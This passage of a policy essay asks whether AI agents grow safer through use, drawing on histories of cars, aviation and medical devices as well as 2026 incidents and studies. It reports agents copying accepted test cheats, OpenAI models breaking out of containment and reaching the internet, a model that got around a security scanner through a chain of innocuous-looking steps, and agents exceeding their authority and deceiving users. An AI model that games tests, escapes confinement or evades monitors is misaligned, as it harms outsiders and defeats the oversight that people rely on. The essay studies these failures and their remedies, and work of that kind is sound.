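The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 7% to 94% is too large to dismiss. Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission, and the agents often gave acceptance as their reason for copying. They may also copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Both explanations are probably partly right, because agents copied an identical cheat more often when it was marked as accepted, but many copied it even when it was marked as rejected.

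Reliability growth depends on engineers removing a fault after each failure. In these teams, a cheat that passed the automatic check made further cheating more likely. Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

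Warnings from honest agents helped if they arrived early. In the networks, these warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds. In a separate experiment on small teams, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore suggests that automated systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted.

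Seeing an accepted cheat often had only a short-lived effect. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The models hadn't changed, so clearing what agents can see of earlier work may remove much of the problem.

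Some models resisted completely, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid notes that another research team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one test is not enough to rank the companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. The experiments show how cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it starts in the teams of agents that businesses use.

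### OpenAI's repairs after its agents escaped

OpenAI's response to several incidents in 2026 is evidence of how quickly a developer can fix a known hazard. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to complete cybersecurity tests. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble.

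OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and wider monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and testing in which models could use tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a company might be tempted to do less of it.

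These changes didn't prevent another escape. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the agent by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, that was about five times the limit.

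OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it planned to resume after confirming that its fixes worked and running more simulated attacks on them. The company abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with better alignment (training that makes a model behave as its developers intend). On October 23, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software), new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly separate tasks. Such testing can expose faults before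 they do harm outside the company.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This figure isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds start at the order, whereas most of the September delay came before anyone stopped the run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the system should now also stop the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. The September run was supposed to stop automatically too, so the new system's performance in a real incident will matter more than its design.

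OpenAI made these repairs within weeks, faster than most of the repairs to cars and medical devices. But they protect against models still in development, so they aren't evidence that products become safe after release. They show that an AI system can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

Another OpenAI repair is closer to what supporters of iterative deployment have in mind. A model employees were using for long tasks got around a security scanner by taking a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused staff use of the model, turned the incidents into tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The company can run those tests on later models, though a new model may find a different way around the safeguards.

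In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI calls for written safety documentation before any advanced training run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, like those the FDA asked infusion pump makers to write, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts it can yet write one as rigorous as those in aviation.

Anthropic took a different position in August, saying that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by late September, it had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

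### Safe because of safeguards, or because of limited ability?

An agent may do little harm because its safeguards work or because it isn't capable of doing more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The argument combines several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm if they misbehaved. Part of the argument relies on experience with earlier models, but the report acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, which would make that experience a poor guide.

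METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepted the conclusion but had much less confidence in the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

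The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. If METR is right, Anthropic can't count on the risk staying low, because limited ability protects people only until somebody builds a more capable model, which AI companies are trying to do as fast as they can.

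METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But no agent managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if people had used it. More capable agents might hide their actions better, and even a large developer may not monitor everything, as OpenAI found in July.

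### Harm per task, and agents outside the main laboratories

There is still no public statistic for AI agents equivalent to road deaths per mile. Calculating one would require counts of both the harm agents do and the tasks they perform. METR's collection can't be used to calculate such a rate because it consists of selected cases, including 18 from METR's own tests.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them and when they report them. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. The research group Transluce separately reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this,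 and the department found no sign that the attempt succeeded.

We know even less about agents that run outside the main laboratories. Anyone can download an open model and run it on a private computer, where its developer can't watch what it does or force an update. The two open models Vaid tested also cheated more after an earlier cheat was accepted, but both were small and gave only single replies, so they are weak evidence about the agents that businesses build from open models. Businesses also connect models to their own tools and data, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that a different setup could change an agent's reliability. Most of what we know therefore comes from companies and researchers who looked for incidents and published them, while a business that never checks what its agents do will appear to have had none.

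## Arguments from these histories to AI agents

AI agents will become safe through use only if four conditions hold. People must notice the agents' failures, the failures must be small enough to recover from, somebody must be able and willing to fix them, and the fixes must keep working when a new model replaces the old one. Airlines meet these conditions well, but American carmakers leave about a quarter of recalled cars unrepaired, even though they often know both the defect and the remedy.

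Use removes a hazard only if all four conditions hold for it. If each condition held for 90% of hazards, independently of the others, use would remove about 66% of them (0.9⁴). The conditions probably aren't independent, because a company that watches its agents closely is also more likely to fix them.

### Do people notice when an agent fails?

A company that runs an agent on its own servers can record every instruction the agent receives and every action it takes. Agents also do so much work that rare faults appear quickly. If an agent performs 10 million tasks a day and a fault deletes a customer's files once in 100,000 tasks, 100 customers will lose files on the first day.

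Use can also expose faults that the developer's tests missed. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

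Many agent failures are harder to notice than a missed diagnosis. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to copy private files may still finish the job its user gave it, so the user has no reason to complain. An agent that cheats on a test appears to have succeeded. Logs would often reveal the problem, but only if somebody reads them, and businesses with sensitive data may not let the provider keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. Experience is therefore likely to reveal obvious mistakes much sooner than successful attacks.

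### Failures too large to learn from

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most failures to be survivable because organizations won't let an agent make important decisions until it has done well at minor tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They accept that a model could behave well only until it gains power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and use better AI to help detect deception.

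Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Some of his former colleagues built a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work the first time it reached the sun. It did, because they understood it well enough to predict how it would behave there. Byrnes expects that AI systems able to run companies and invent new technologies will one day have their first real chance to take power permanently. Nobody understands such systems well enough to predict what they would do, and safe tests can't reproduce that situation.

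Byrnes doesn't think gradual progress solves this. If a large enough nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, setting off smaller bombs first, each more powerful than the last, doesn't make the full-sized one safe.

One reader replied that developers will run many agents, so the reliable ones can guard against the others. This could help a great deal if the agents fail independently. If each of three checkers misses a dangerous action once in 100 times, all three will miss it only once in a million. But three copies of the same model may miss the same actions, and then they are hardly better than one. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread between agents built on the same model, which is a reason to doubt that such agents would fail independently.

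The older technologies can't settle this dispute, because society recovered from all their accidents. But recent events weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that the risks come mainly from deploying AI and not from developing it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and nobody had yet trusted them with important work. That failure was survivable, like all known agent failures, but METR's review of Anthropic suggests that this may be due more to the models' limited abilities than to safeguards.

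### What a provider can fix

A hosted agent runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can repair every copy at once, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the agent. Old versions don't stay in use for 15 years the way old cars do.

The provider can also limit the harm from a new fault by releasing each version to a few customers first. In the example of the agent that deletes files, suppose the provider needs five reports to recognize the fault and another day to fix it. If every customer has the new version, the five reports arrive in a little over an hour, but about 100 more customers lose files during the day of repair. If only 1% of customers have it, the reports take about five days to arrive, but only one more customer is likely to lose files during the repair.

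The same central control lets a mistake reach every user at once. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty update to a popular security program that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a vulnerability in it can exploit them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

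A provider also can't fix what its customers control. If a business gives an agent the password to its payment system, the agent still has that access after the provider improves the model. The provider may not be able to tell whether a task is harmful. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, a model is asked to write a persuasive email, with no information about whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. Each business therefore has to make some repairs itself. Similarly, SQL injection persisted because no one could fix every website's code centrally.

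Developers of downloadable models can't monitor them or force an update, so they lose nearly all the advantages of hosting. Gailmard and colleagues add that people who adapt a model can accidentally weaken its safety features.

Narayanan and Kapoor still favor making powerful models widely available, because open models reduce dependence on a few companies and let more researchers study the risks. They acknowledge that proprietary models may be easier to monitor, and that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Hosting clearly makes agents faster to repair, but it may not be better overall.

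### Will companies make the repairs?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will often give companies enough reason to control their agents, because an agent that makes too many errors isn't worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed. They believe Waymo's safety helped it succeed commercially. But these are only a few companies, and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its license, so regulation contributed to the result. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that companies in many industries have neglected safety when other people bore the harm, and they want regulation to fill such gaps.

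Kroll and colleagues argue that before most disasters, people in the organization knew about the hazard, but schedules, profits and a dislike of bad news kept them from acting. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, such as constant time pressure and safety reviewers who can't veto a release.

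Kroll and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from disasters, so it doesn't show how often companies heed warnings. But they also describe a success, which large internet companies call site reliability engineering. A team might promise that its service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If it uses up this "error budget", it delays new features. Kroll and colleagues say the rule works because managers commit to it in advance and have to justify exceptions.

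An AI company could set a similar error budget for wrong refunds or unauthorized actions. The method would be less reliable where the harm falls on strangers, because the company would have weaker commercial reasons to prevent that harm than an internet company has to prevent outages. It would also be unsuitable for catastrophes, because it allows some failures.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, observes that effective safety norms for new technologies have often taken many decades to develop, and met resistance even once they were well established. Dobbe regards safety as a property of the whole system, including its users and the organizations around it, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. On this view, a model can't be safe on its own, because the same model may be harmless in a library and dangerous in a hospital.

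Airlines could finish nearly all of the A320 repair in three days because governments had spent decades building a system of investigators and binding orders, so the quick repair is consistent with Dobbe's timescale. Providers of hosted agents already have the technical means to make repairs quickly, but no comparable institutions yet exist to make them do so.

### Does a fix work on the next model?

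Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that lessons from one model will transfer reliably to the next. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones, and Trager wasn't convinced by the company's suggestion that the differences would be small.

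If programmers change ten lines of a program and it starts to fail, they can start by checking those lines, but a newly trained model can differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody can list. Releasing new models more often doesn't solve this if each one still changes a lot.

A model can build up a long record even in a short working life. At 10 million tasks a day, an agent performs about 1.8 billion tasks in six months. If none of them led to a serious failure, the rule of three would put its rate of serious failure below about one in 600 million tasks. But that limit applies only to that model, under the conditions in which people used it. If the company replaces the model, nobody knows how much of the record still applies.

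Some lessons from these histories apply to AI agents. Developers can turn past incidents into tests for later models, and newer models break fewer rules in simulated customer service. But OpenAI's models showed no clear decline in cheating over three successive versions. Protections outside the model are probably more durable than changes to its behavior. For example, a payment limit that the bank enforces works the same way whichever model makes the request.

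The burden of proof also matters more when experience with one model transfers poorly to the next. According to Nolan, Brundage criticized OpenAI's statement for seeming to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would stop releasing models. Experience with an old model can rarely provide such evidence about a new one.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

Gailmard and colleagues propose an adverse event reporting system for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe incidents, while users and businesses could voluntarily report lesser harms. They compared 11 existing systems and concluded that a new one should start with a narrow definition of an adverse event, because a broad one can overwhelm the regulator with reports of minor events. The infusion pump database supports this advice, since it received so many reports about cracked cases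 that its totals were useless for measuring harm to patients.

A narrow definition has a drawback too, because it could exclude near misses. In aviation, reports of near misses have exposed hazards before anyone died, so the voluntary part of the system would be as important as the mandatory part. Many people won't volunteer reports that could get them sued or punished. The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects pilots who report honest mistakes, and a reporting system for AI would need to protect people in a similar way. Companies would also have to disclose how many tasks their agents perform, so that regulators could calculate the rate of incidents.

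To explain why an agent failed, an independent investigator would need the agent's logs, the exact version of the model and a list of the tools it could use, as well as reports of the failure. Kroll and colleagues compare such records to the flight recorders in aircraft. They note that programming tools preserve old versions of software automatically, but developers seldom keep good records of the reasons for their decisions. Providers should also keep retired models available for investigators. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the Therac-25 failure at Hamilton even though they still had the machine, and it would be harder to explain a failure by a model that no longer existed.

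### Outside audits

An audit can find a hazard before it causes an accident. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine AI companies' models, security and decision-making, with access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

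Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend periodic checks of things that change slowly, such as management, and new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. They also want to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, as vendors could under the Common Criteria.

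Early steamboat inspections show why an audit also needs a clear standard. In 1838 Congress required inspectors to check that steamboats had sound hulls and safe boilers, but didn't define either. Local judges appointed the inspectors and struggled to find people who understood steamboats and had no financial interest in them. Standards differed from place to place, and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress specified a pressure test and the permitted boiler materials, but enforcement remained weak. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 or more people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

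### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as based on the same core template. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the laws' reporting deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit rule.

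| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

The reporting duties cover only very serious events. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's list includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Developers would probably not have to report an agent that deletes a company's database or pays a fraudster, although most of the lessons about agents are likely to come from such cases. In addition, the duty falls on the developers of powerful models, while many failures will happen at the businesses that use them.

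New York exempts the reports from its public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but other developers won't learn about a hazard unless the state tells them. Illinois will publish combined information about incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

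New York's attorney general has also announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The unit will look for violations, whereas air accident investigators look for causes and don't assign blame. A company that fears prosecution may be less open about its mistakes.

The Illinois audit has a weakness similar to that of the 1838 steamboat law. It checks compliance, but developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak one. Companies must publish a redacted report, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so outsiders will at least be able to see some of the findings. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit.

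AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this general approach, arguing that regulation should start with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies choose their methods, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act regulates many AI systems according to their use. Gailmard and colleagues report that it requires human oversight and continued monitoring of high-risk systems, and that companies must notify authorities of serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents. An outside body must assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The Act's requirements take effect in stages over several years.

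Congress could still replace the American state laws. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have required audits of leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), a stricter audit requirement than in any of the three states. Federal attempts to override state laws were still in dispute in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

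### Limiting what an agent can do

Limits on an agent's powers can prevent harm before anyone has noticed, reported or explained a fault. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, making its actions reversible where possible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. These limits work whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed an attacker or broke a rule to finish its job. The hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 protected patients in the same way.

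Asking a person to approve every action is a much weaker protection. If an agent takes 500 actions a day, a supervisor who spends ten seconds on each will spend about 83 minutes a day checking. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the supervisor will see one every two days and will probably stop paying attention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervisors to end up approving actions without checking them. Kroll and colleagues add that the supervisor may be blamed for a failure that nobody in that position could reliably prevent. After an Uber test car killed a person in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognize the victim. It would be better to require approval only for the few actions that can't be undone, such as sending money or deleting the last copy of a file.

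Limits on access can also fail. An agent may do harm through a series of permitted steps, as happened when an OpenAI model got around a security scanner. Very capable models may escape the software that confines them, and OpenAI's strongest models have already done so in tests. Businesses will be tempted to loosen the limits once an agent has worked well for a year, as AECL did when it left some interlocks out of the Therac-25 because earlier machines had a good record.
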